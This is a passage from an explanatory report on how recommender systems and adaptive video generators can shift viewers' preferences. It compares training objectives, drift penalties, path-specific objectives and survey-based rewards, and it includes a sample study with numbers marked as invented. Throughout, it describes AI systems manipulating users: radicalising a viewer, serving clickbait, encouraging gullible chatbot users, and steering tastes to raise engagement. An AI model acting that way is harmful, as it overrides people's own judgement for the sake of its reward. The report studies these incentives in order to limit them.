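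A forecast is also different from a wish. Ruth may expect to watch more pranks by spring and hope that she won't.

General wishes may last longer than everyday tastes. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to 530 people from the PRISM dataset after about 22 months and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. Participants could then edit the text, and the average and spread of their edits imply that more than a fifth of them changed something. It is also easy to agree with your own words when you are shown them, so it would be safer to ask people afresh before showing them their old answer.

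*HorizonBench* also tests whether an AI system can detect preference changes from conversations, which could make surveys unnecessary. The simulated users' preferences change after a life event that they mention in passing. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra picked the reply that suited the user's current preference 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, where guessing would give 20%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. The questions are deliberately hard, but the results suggest that asking people is still worthwhile.

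### Judging the change from where it ends

The endorsement condition that Kanwal and Tran propose depends on $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$, which is how dissatisfied the viewer is, at the end, with what happened. They count her as dissatisfied if she would rather have had some readily available alternative, but they leave open how to measure this in a real person.

One simple way would be to have her rate what happened and the best available alternative, τ′, and take the difference, with a minimum of zero:

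$$D_{\text{refl}} = \max\bigl(0,\ V_{\theta_T}(\tau') - V_{\theta_T}(\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $V_{\theta_T}$ is the rating the viewer gives at the end. In the earlier example, the feed left Ruth's rating of gardening at 6 but raised her rating of pranks from 4 to 10. By her final ratings she has nothing to regret, so her dissatisfaction is zero. It would be 2 by her original ratings.

Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a longer window. Suppose researchers ask Ruth at four points, starting before anything has changed. If her rating of pranks climbs slowly, from 4 to 5, 6 and 7, her dissatisfaction is 2, 1, 0 and 0, which averages 0.75. If her rating jumps at once, from 4 to 10, and stays there, the average is 0.5, so the feed that changes her faster scores better. A separate limit on the speed of change, which Kanwal and Tran also want, could catch the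 sudden jump, but it isn't a measure of endorsement.

Like Alice, who stopped feeling guilty about eating badly, Ruth could come to judge by new standards. If the generator often showed her a cheerful host who teased people for taking their gardens too seriously, she might decide she used to be a bit of a snob. Her dissatisfaction would then be zero partly because of the teasing.

Researchers can gather evidence without settling which of the two Ruths should judge. They can record her wishes before she starts. At the end, they can explain how the system chose her clips, show her what she once wanted and ask again. Her approval is better evidence if she still gives it after this. They can also ask what Li and colleagues recommend asking about an AI's advice: whether she understood its purpose, considered real alternatives and could have declined.

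Researchers could also run a randomised trial in which only some people use the generator. They would then describe to everyone an imaginary viewer whose tastes changed from gardening to pranks, and ask whether the change was a good one. If people who used the generator approve more often than people who didn't, the generator has probably shifted their standards as well as their tastes.

### A sample study with invented numbers

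Suppose researchers randomly divide 900 people into three equal groups for eight weeks. The first group uses an adaptive generator every evening. The second uses a non-adaptive one, which shows each person the clips made for a randomly chosen member of the first group. Both groups watch the same clips overall, but only the first gets clips tuned to the person watching. The third group gets no generated clips.

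Before the study, each participant watches short samples of 30 kinds of clip, rates each kind from 0 to 100 and chooses between pairs of clips. Participants also say, for each kind, whether they would welcome or dislike coming to like it more. The list has to be long because nobody knows in advance which kinds the generator will steer a particular viewer toward.

The wording of each question should stay the same throughout the study. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study of flattering chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues, asked one question about "an AI chatbot" in general at the start, but its weekly questions were about the participant's own chatbot, so the researchers couldn't use the first answer to adjust the later ones.

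Asking people about their future tastes might also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran regard eliciting a preference as itself an intervention. To measure this effect, a small extra group could use the adaptive generator without answering the questions about wishes.

After eight weeks, everyone stops for four weeks and then repeats the ratings. The break helps separate lasting tastes from passing ones. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. But they chose immediately afterwards, so the researchers couldn't rule out a brief after-effect, which was one reason they then ran a month-long study. A delay also matters for measuring approval, because the early appeal of the friendly chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested didn't last.

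Researchers should follow up with everyone, including people who quit. Otherwise the results would leave out viewers who quit because they disliked what was happening to them, and the generator would seem more popular than it was.

Here are invented average ratings for prank clips:

| Group | Before | After 8 weeks | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive generator | 40 | 58 | 52 |
| Non-adaptive generator | 40 | 50 | 46 |
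| No exposure | 40 | 43 | 43 |

By the end of the break, the adaptive group has drifted by 12 points and the unexposed group by 3, which is the estimate of natural drift. The other 9 points are the induced shift, of which 3 come from watching generated clips at all (46 − 43) and 6 from tuning them to the viewer (52 − 46). The induced shift was 15 points just before the break, so 6 points faded within four weeks.

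Averages don't show who endorses the change. The researchers therefore take everyone whose rating of pranks rose by at least 15 points and stayed up after the break, and sort them by what they wanted beforehand and what they think now. These numbers, out of 300 in each group, are also invented:

| Wish beforehand | View afterwards | Adaptive | Non-adaptive | No exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would welcome it | Approves | 30 | 24 | 15 |
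| Would welcome it | Disapproves | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Would dislike it | Disapproves | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Would dislike it | Approves | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 102 | 60 | 30 |

If the company surveyed only its own users at the end, it could truthfully announce that 66 of the 102 people whose tastes had changed (65%) were happy about it. But 36 of those 66 had said beforehand that they didn't want the change.

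The clearest evidence of harm is the 24 people who disliked the idea beforehand and still do. Six people in the unexposed group ended up in the same position, so the system probably accounts for about 18 of the 24, or 6% of its users. With groups this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 28 people. The estimate assumes that the system didn't also prevent some changes that would have happened otherwise. The 12 people who welcomed the change and then regretted it are less worrying, because they got what they asked for.

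For simplicity, everyone in the example had a view beforehand. Many real viewers would have none, and a study would have to report them separately because they have no earlier view for their later approval to contradict. Volunteers would also have agreed to a study that might change their tastes, so they probably mind such changes less than other people do.

### A case that stays ambiguous

Ruth is one of the 36 people in the adaptive group who disliked the idea and now approve. Before the study, she rated pranks at 40 and wrote that she didn't want to spend her evenings on them. After the break, she rates them at 75 and says she is glad, because she used to be too serious and now has something to laugh about with her nephew.

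The researchers show Ruth what she wrote and explain how the generator chose her clips. She thinks about it for a week and still approves. When asked about the imaginary viewer, 55% of the adaptive group approve of that viewer's change, compared with 40% of the unexposed group (these figures are also invented). So the generator seems to have made some people more accepting of this kind of change, but the researchers can't tell from the group figures whether Ruth is one of them.

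The researchers also can't be sure that the generator changed her taste. Six people in the unexposed group made the same shift, so about 6 of the 36 might have done so without any generated clips. She could well be one of them, because her nephew keeps sending her prank videos.

The study can therefore estimate how many people like Ruth the system produces (about 30 more than without it) but not whether it wronged her. Researchers should report those 30 separately. Counting them as approvals would let a system improve its score by getting better at winning people over, while counting them as rejections would treat every such change of mind as bad, even if it was for the better. Asking Ruth again in a year would help if she had come to regret the change, but if she were still happy with it, her case would remain unclear.

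## Training objectives that limit a system's influence on the viewer

A company could train its generator differently from the start instead of waiting for a trial to measure how many viewers have ended up like Ruth. If the system isn't rewarded for changing viewers, or is penalized for it, training should produce less of that behavior. Deciding what to reward instead is difficult because any rating has to come from some version of the viewer, and the system may be able to affect which version does the rating.

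Carroll and colleagues, who introduced Bob and the conspiracy content in 2024, compare eight objectives. ("Preferences" in the table covers everything that affects how someone rates the system, including beliefs and moods.)

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Incentive that remains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | To turn people into ones who give higher ratings | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
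| Final reward | The person's at the end | To win over the final self by any means | Converts Bob even at a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | To keep people as they were, and sometimes to change them | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | To change people whenever their unassisted selves would rate the result highly | Can still push people into lives they hate |
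| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences evolve | None | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | To use any influence that pays off at once | Favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person, which the designers pick | To bring about whatever that version rates highly, even if it changes the person | Someone has to decide which version is right |
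| ParetoUD | Those of every version the system could bring about | To use only influence that every version accepts | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight training objectives they compare either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

### Short horizons and clickbait

Training a system to maximize only the reward from its next step seems like the simplest remedy. It removes the incentive to build up Ruth's taste for pranks for the sake of later reward, provided that outer training loops and retraining don't bring that incentive back. The system could still learn to influence viewers in ways that increase reward immediately.

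Suppose that while Ruth trusts her feed, she watches six minutes of a gardening clip with an honest title and eight minutes of one misleadingly titled "You won't believe what he found under the roses". The misleading clip makes her distrust the feed, so she watches only two minutes of the next clip if its title is honest and one minute if it isn't. An honest clip restores her trust.

A myopic system shows clickbait whenever the viewer trusts it, so it gets eight minutes, then two, then eight again, for an average of five. Showing only honest clips would get six. A system that maximizes the total over two clips shows an honest clip first and clickbait second, for 14 minutes. But if it makes a new two-clip plan every evening, it only ever shows the first clip of each plan, so it never shows clickbait. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their own clickbait example. A system that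 plans once for a fixed period saves the clickbait for the last step, and one that keeps replanning with a horizon of at least two steps never uses it.

Training over a longer horizon can also reward other kinds of influence, so no single horizon is safe against every kind. Designers would need to know which kinds of influence their product makes possible.

### Scoring by the original preferences

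If each step is scored by Ruth's original preferences, each prank video earns four minutes, as it would have at the start, and each gardening video earns six, so gardening scores higher at every horizon.

This works less well for someone whose original preferences were bad. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company records what he wants. The system's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he lost interest, it would gain by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Recording Bob's preferences again every few months may not help, because by then the system has kept him wanting more of the same content.

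Training a system to satisfy a person's original preferences can also reward it for changing those preferences. Parfit's would-be poet longs to write but hates writing once he starts. Because he originally rates writing highly, the best policy is to push him into it and keep pushing, even though he then rates each further step at −10. Scoring by natural shifts, meaning the preferences he would have had without the assistant, gives the same result, because he would have gone on longing to write. Under final reward, the best policy is to make him write until the last step and then let him stop. Presumably his old ambition returns when he stops, and he then approves of having written.

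Fixed preferences also bring back clickbait. The original Ruth trusts the feed and would watch eight minutes of the clip about the spoon. If she scores every step, clickbait earns eight minutes a night at any horizon, because she never becomes disillusioned. Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example has this result under both initial and natural shifts reward. Training needs to account for Ruth's loss of trust, even though it is a change in her.

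### Giving every version of the viewer a veto

The last objective in the table doesn't try to pick the right version of the viewer. It requires a policy π to satisfy

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, Θ contains every version of the person that the system could bring about, and $V_\theta$ is the total rating that version θ would give. Carroll and colleagues call this condition "unambiguous desirability", which is the UD in the name. "Pareto" refers to how the objective chooses among the policies that pass. It picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version without doing worse for another.

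The condition allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an assistant may push Taylor towards either career.

It allows no conspiracy clips for Bob. On the ratings used earlier, each clip leaves the original Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so even one triggers a veto.

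Constrained real-time reward is stricter, because it forbids any change in how preferences evolve, including changes that every version of the viewer would welcome. Carroll and colleagues apply it to five examples, and doing nothing is an optimal policy in all of them. They suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is fair to ask about a feed that exists to fill Ruth's evenings, but less fair to ask about a language course or a therapist, which are meant to change people.

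### Penalising drift

The natural shifts reward requires an estimate of how a viewer's preferences would have changed without the system. An earlier paper by Carroll and colleagues (2022) shows how a company might estimate this from its logs and then penalise a system for moving preferences away from that estimate.

The logs contain the lists that users saw and the items they picked, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network that takes a user's history and outputs a probability for each set of preferences she might have at the next step. A fixed rule then turns preferences into choices. In their experiments, the chance that a user with preferences *u* picks item *x* from a list is proportional to

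$$P(x \text{ in list})\; e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

The first factor is how common that kind of item is in the list, $x \cdot u$ is the item's value to the user, and a larger β means the user chooses less randomly. Averaging over the preferences she might have predicts what she will pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users actually picked.

The designers can then use the network to simulate Ruth. They give it her history, let a proposed policy offer a list, draw a pick from the predicted probabilities, add that pick to the history and repeat. After many such runs, they can estimate how the policy would change her preferences before they try it on any real viewer.

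Carroll and colleagues name a few preference changes that they somewhat trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat anything far from these as suspect, without attempting to define bad changes. One safe shift is no change, so that preferences stay at $u_0$. The other is the drift under random recommendations, which they use as a stand-in for natural drift. Ideally, they would use the drift of a person who could see and process all existing content, without a feed narrowing it down. Nobody can collect data on such a person, but random recommendations at least remove the feed's selection of content.

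They measure the distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift as

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user picks at step *t* under policy π, $u_t^{\pi}$ represents her preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. The formula compares how much she values each item with how much she would have valued it under the safe shift.

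Suppose Ruth's rating of gardening stays at 6 while her rating of pranks rises from 4 to 10, and take her initial preferences as the safe shift. Each prank clip then adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the distance and each gardening clip adds nothing, although her tastes have changed by the same amount either way. The formula therefore measures how much the system benefits from a change, not how large the change is. The distance can also be negative. If pranks had lowered her rating of gardening to 3, each gardening clip would add 3 − 6 = −3.

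The penalised objective adds the safe versions' ratings to the user's own:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^{\pi} \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

where $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is her preferences under random recommendations. In the experiments, both weights, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, were 1. (This is equivalent to subtracting a third of each distance from engagement and multiplying the result by three.)

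With these weights, three Ruths rate every clip. If random clips would not change her tastes, all three rate gardening at 6, for a total of 18. Her first prank gets 4 from each, or 12. The second gets 7 from the real Ruth and 4 from each of the others, or 15. From the third onwards, pranks get 10 + 4 + 4 = 18, which only ties with gardening, so the system never makes up the points it lost on the first two. If she could come to rate pranks at 11, however, they would earn a higher total than gardening over a long enough horizon. A penalty of this kind reduces the incentive to influence the viewer, but a large enough gain in enthusiasm can still outweigh it.

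### The simulated results

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the estimates. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle. All the users started with preferences near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there. At each step, users' preferences shifted towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic model.

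The table gives the average total for four ways of training the system.

| Training | Engagement | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement by driving users' preferences into one small region. The items those users chose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The myopic system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, users of the long-horizon system chose items worth 6.21 by their initial preferences and 5.28 by their preferences at the time they chose.

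Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. Engagement is only about 8% lower than with the unpenalised myopic system, but it is about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon one, and few companies would consider that slight. The gains in the other two columns are expected, because the training rewarded them directly. They show that a learner can find a policy that satisfies all three sets of preferences fairly well, but whether users are better off depends on whether the shifts classed as safe really are safe.

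Those systems trained on the simulated users themselves. A company would have to train on the network's imitation of its users, so the researchers tried that too. The penalty still worked, raising the rating by initial preferences from −1.24 to 5.61. But the network greatly overestimated the sum of the three ratings for the unpenalised system, at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. For the penalised system, its estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. A company using the network would have ranked the two systems correctly but greatly underestimated the harm from the worse one.

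Besides varied logs, the method needs a roughly correct choice rule, although a moderately wrong one did little damage in the tests. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which long-horizon training would lead the system to manipulate users, and real settings may differ. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which could take much more data to learn.

Even with perfect estimates, the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If Ruth wanted to learn to love opera, a system that helped her would lose points under the preferences of both safe versions of her, because neither likes opera.

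### Removing the reward for influence

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) try to remove the reward for influence instead of penalizing it. They use the same kind of causal diagram as Kasirzadeh and Evans, and prove that a system can have an incentive to control something in the diagram if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's decision, through that thing, to the reward.

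On a feed, one such chain runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to her clicks. Everitt and colleagues keep the first link, since what people read will affect them anyway. They remove the second with the fix described earlier, which rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences rather than for her actual clicks.

The model has to predict what the original user would do, and training it on ordinary click data can prevent this. Suppose the logs contain thousands of viewers who saw three pranks and then watched a fourth to the end. A model trained on them will predict that Ruth will watch a fourth prank for ten minutes, and the system will once again gain from showing her the first three. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises this objection and notes that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different way of calculating the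 predictions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. The designers then reward only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part. Write *a* for the action, $\bar a$ for some default action, and $Z_a$ and $Z_{\bar a}$ for Ruth's tastes after each. Ordinary training maximises the first of these quantities, and a path-specific objective maximises the second:

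$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(a, Z_a)\right] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[R(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

This training scores the system on what it shows, using the tastes the viewer would have had under the default. If the default doesn't change her tastes, ten prank clips score 40 minutes and ten gardening clips score 60. Under ordinary training, they score 91 and 60.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in $Z_{\bar a}$. The designers can simulate how tastes would evolve under a policy they trust, assume a rule for how tastes evolve, or hold tastes fixed at their current values. The proposal by Everitt and colleagues uses the third method.

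In a small example, a system is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream is nearly gone by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. With ordinary training, the system pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate, it goes the long way, but it still takes the short way if the person ends up in the river for some other reason.

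On a feed, this means that if Ruth's nephew gives her a taste for pranks, the system will start showing her pranks, which seems reasonable. It will also do so if she got the taste from pranks the system showed her while trying things out. Training gave the system no incentive to cause that change, but the system still benefits from it.

### Why influence can remain

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, where showing people a topic always increases their interest in it. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a feed may legitimately earn loyalty through good service. The outer training loop then scored each learner as if users' interests had followed the default.

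All three defaults slowed the drift in viewers' interests by similar amounts but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even a feed that picked topics at random caused some drift, and an accurate feed caused more because it showed people the same topics more often.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hold them against pressure from many sides. A taste in evening videos faces much less pressure and may be less stable. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a case in which the content that best suits a user's current views happens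 to radicalise that user. A system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show that content.

A narrow definition of "incentive" can hide this problem. Everitt and colleagues don't count side effects, so a system can have no incentive in their sense even if every optimal policy changes the viewer in the same way. Carroll and colleagues chose a broader definition for this reason. Under that definition, which this report has used so far, a path-specific objective can still create an influence incentive.

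The designers' choice of what to classify as delicate also matters. If they included Ruth's trust in the feed, they would bring back the problem with clickbait, because the calculation would assume that she never became disillusioned. Leaving loyalty out, as in the simulation, avoids this. But someone must still distinguish loyalty from habit, because a feed that makes Ruth unable to put her phone down also brings her back every evening.

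The calculation also needs a Ruth who has watched ten pranks but has the tastes of a Ruth who hasn't, and no experiment can produce her. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem which implies that experiments alone can't determine these path-specific effects beyond a single step. The designers have to simulate them or make further assumptions.

### What changes for a generator

The tests of drift penalties and path-specific objectives used invented users and existing content, and the comparison of the eight objectives was purely theoretical. Newer work on drift isn't necessarily closer to real products. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's 2025 model, in which viewers pull back, also concerns a recommender and has no data from people. A trial like the eight-week one described earlier could test these objectives by adding a group whose generator is trained with a penalty.

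The designers would first have to decide what to compare the generator with. A recommender can show random items because somebody has already made them, but a generator has no catalogue to draw from. Random pixels would be noise, and random prompts would reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. A more workable default is the same generator without access to Ruth's history. But that generator has its own style, and if people come to like what they see, it will move their preferences towards that style. A penalty that treated this movement as the safe shift would ignore any change that both generators cause.

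"Doing nothing" is just as hard to define, and changing the definition can reverse what an objective permits. Suppose every version of Ruth has a veto. Her original self rates an evening of gardening at 6 and one of pranks at 4, while her later self rates them at 6 and 10. If doing nothing means showing gardening clips, the original Ruth vetoes pranks. If it means a blank screen, which both rate at zero, the rule allows pranks every night, because even the original Ruth prefers pranks to nothing. One of the most cautious objectives in the table would then permit the change it should prevent. Carroll and colleagues met a mild version of this problem in their clickbait example, where they counted ordinary news as doing nothing and admit that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. They advise particular caution about influence wherever doing nothing is hard to define, as it seems to be for an adaptive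 generator.

Learning preferences from logs would also need a different rule. The rule in the 2022 experiments divides probability among the items on a list. If a generator plays one clip at a time, the list has one item, which gets a probability of 100% whatever Ruth likes. The designers would have to include closing the app as an option, or model how long she watches. The network would also have to predict her reactions to clips unlike any in the logs. It already scored the worst policy too favorably when the system had only six kinds of list to offer. A generator trained against the network could search a far larger range of clips, and would probably find some that the network wrongly scored as harmless.

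Myopic training, which rewards a system only for the current clip, may protect viewers less when the system makes the content. A recommender can't change the clips it picks, but a generator controls all ten minutes of a clip and can use the first three to make the viewer want the other seven. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to encourage gullible users over one or two exchanges, so short horizons aren't enough to prevent manipulation.

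It isn't always clear which objective a chatbot has. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of replies. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is myopic if we count each reply as one step. If we count each word or part of a word as a step, it looks more like final reward, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed her. A thumbs-up after each turn resembles real-time reward, and a single rating at the end of the conversation resembles final reward.

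Scoring clips with a frozen model of Ruth's tastes is probably the easiest of these ideas to apply to generators, because companies already train them on predicted reactions. Kuaishou would need to stop its interest predictions from following every new click, and then decide how often to update the model. With weekly updates, accidental changes in her tastes would accumulate. Suppose the system shows her a few pranks while exploring, and these add a minute a week to how long she would watch one. The model at first predicts four minutes for a prank, and after three updates it predicts seven, more than the six for gardening. From then on pranks score highest and the system shows them every evening, although the training never rewarded it for changing her tastes. Updating less often would slow this down, but the system would then spend longer choosing clips for tastes she no longer had.

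## Training objectives that reward what viewers want on reflection

A generator could leave Ruth's tastes unchanged and still fill her evenings with clips she regrets watching. Limits on influence don't fix that, because they restrict how a system may change her without improving its training objective. Another approach is to reward the system in training for what viewers want on reflection instead of what they do in the moment.

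### Two selves in one viewer

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a company can misjudge what its users want even if it cares only about their welfare. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

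Kleinberg and colleagues model a viewer as two selves. The impulsive self goes straight on to the next clip if the current one appeals to it. The deliberate self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Once a session has started, the deliberate self can close the app only after a clip that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The researchers treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

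Suppose each clip is worth $\bar v$ on average to Ruth's deliberate self until she has had enough, and nothing after that. After each clip, she still wants more with probability *q*. Her impulsive self carries on regardless with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". Each clip also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. The expected number of clips, *T*, and the expected value of the session to her deliberate self, *S*, are

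$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The terms with *q* cover the clips she wanted, and the terms with *p* cover the ones she watched because she couldn't stop. If the value would be negative, she never opens the app, and both totals are zero. The table uses $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$.

| Chance that a clip hooks her (*p*) | Clips watched | Value to her deliberate self |
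|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

If a company made its clips steadily more moreish, Ruth's sessions would grow by up to 50%, to 15 clips when *p* is about 0.83, and then she would abruptly quit. The company could not predict this from session length alone. If it had instead held her interest for longer, by raising *q* to about 0.93 and leaving *p* at zero, she would have watched 14 clips, the same number as when *p* is 0.8, but they would have been worth 7 to her instead of 1.

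Moreish content isn't always bad, because clips that are hard to stop watching may also be better. If $\bar v$ is $1.5 + p$, the best value of *p* for Ruth is about 0.68. Her session is then worth 9.7, even though she stays about two clips too long. It would therefore be a mistake to train a system to minimise regretted viewing, which, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, is also zero for people who avoid a platform altogether.

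In this model, watching clips never changes what Ruth likes, so the gap between her behaviour and her judgement doesn't come from a change in her preferences. The model also doesn't address cases where a system has changed what a viewer wants on reflection. But under the model, a company still has a reason to ask viewers what they think of their sessions, because it can't infer that from session length.

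### Recommending what people ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built a recommender using questions about what people would ideally want to read. They call a preference ideal if the person would like to have it, which makes it a kind of meta-preference. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both answers for ten articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

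In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. The recommendation was either random or the article that one of the two models predicted they would most want to read. They could accept it or get a random article from the ten instead. Everyone then read the recommended article, even if they had declined it, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who had wanted to read it.

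The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. The ratings are on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

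People who received ideal recommendations would also pay 19% more per month for the service. The 12-percentage-point loss in clicks applies only where the models disagreed. If the three groups were about equal in size, the models agreed for roughly four people in ten, so the loss across everyone would be closer to 7 points.

One objection is that people give idealised answers. Ruth might say she ideally wants a documentary about soil because it sounds like something a serious gardener would watch. The experiment partly addresses this, because participants had to read what they had supposedly wanted and still felt better off. But someone who has just read personal finance tips, which the ideal model favoured over a paternity scandal, may feel obliged to call them useful. Even the ideal recommendations scored just below the middle of the scale for making people feel better off.

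The experiment also gave each person only one recommended article. People might have left after a month of worthy articles that they enjoyed less. A company could guard against this by mixing the two kinds of prediction and by checking some weeks later which articles people are still glad to have read, though Khambatta and colleagues didn't test either safeguard.

### Surveys in live feeds

Some companies already train on survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that ranks short videos using viewers' direct feedback as well as likes and watch time. Facebook asks randomly selected viewers "How well does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Behaviour can be a poor substitute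 for asking. When Meta introduced buttons for seeing more or less of something in 2022, it noted that users sometimes like a post and then ask for less of the same.

But few people answer surveys. Meta (2026) calls the answers "extremely sparse" and fills the gaps with a "perception layer", a model that predicts what a viewer would have answered. Its inputs include the system's existing predictions of what the viewer will do. So for most viewers and videos, the system uses a predicted survey answer that depends partly on predicted engagement.

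Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a way to use surveys that needs far fewer answers. A company can survey viewers to check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. If they do, it can keep training on its plentiful engagement data, and if they don't, it should rely on that data less. It can also compare satisfaction after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop watching.

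Live tests of survey-based ranking have gone well by the companies' own measures. Meta reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that satisfaction, watch time and retention rose in a seven-day test on a short-video platform. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports small further gains from correcting for bias in such satisfaction data, in another seven-day test. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey-based signal that improved engagement and retention and reduced people's exposure to low-quality content.

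Satisfaction and engagement seem to have moved in the same direction in all these tests. That is good news, but it means the tests give little evidence of what a company would do if the two conflicted, as they did for Khambatta and colleagues. Companies are also less likely to launch, or write papers about, a system that makes people happier but reduces watch time. *MTRec* (2025) describes a model that estimates viewers' inner satisfaction, but the evidence it gives from its live test is a rise of about 7% in average viewing time. More moreish clips would also have raised viewing time in the example with two selves, so the rise alone doesn't show that viewers were more satisfied.

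Meta's question is also about the viewer's current interests. If a feed had given Ruth a taste for pranks, she could truthfully answer that a prank matched her interests very well. Training on her answers would then create an incentive to turn her into someone who gives higher ratings, as real-time reward does.

Pinterest has tried a signal that requires no survey. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender that considers whether people later return to the items they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Going back to a saved planting guide a week later is probably a more considered choice than pausing on a video. But people also return to things out of habit or compulsion, which this signal can't distinguish from approval.

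### Reward models built through conversation

A survey takes a few seconds, which isn't much time for reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* tests a slower method that builds a separate reward model for each person.

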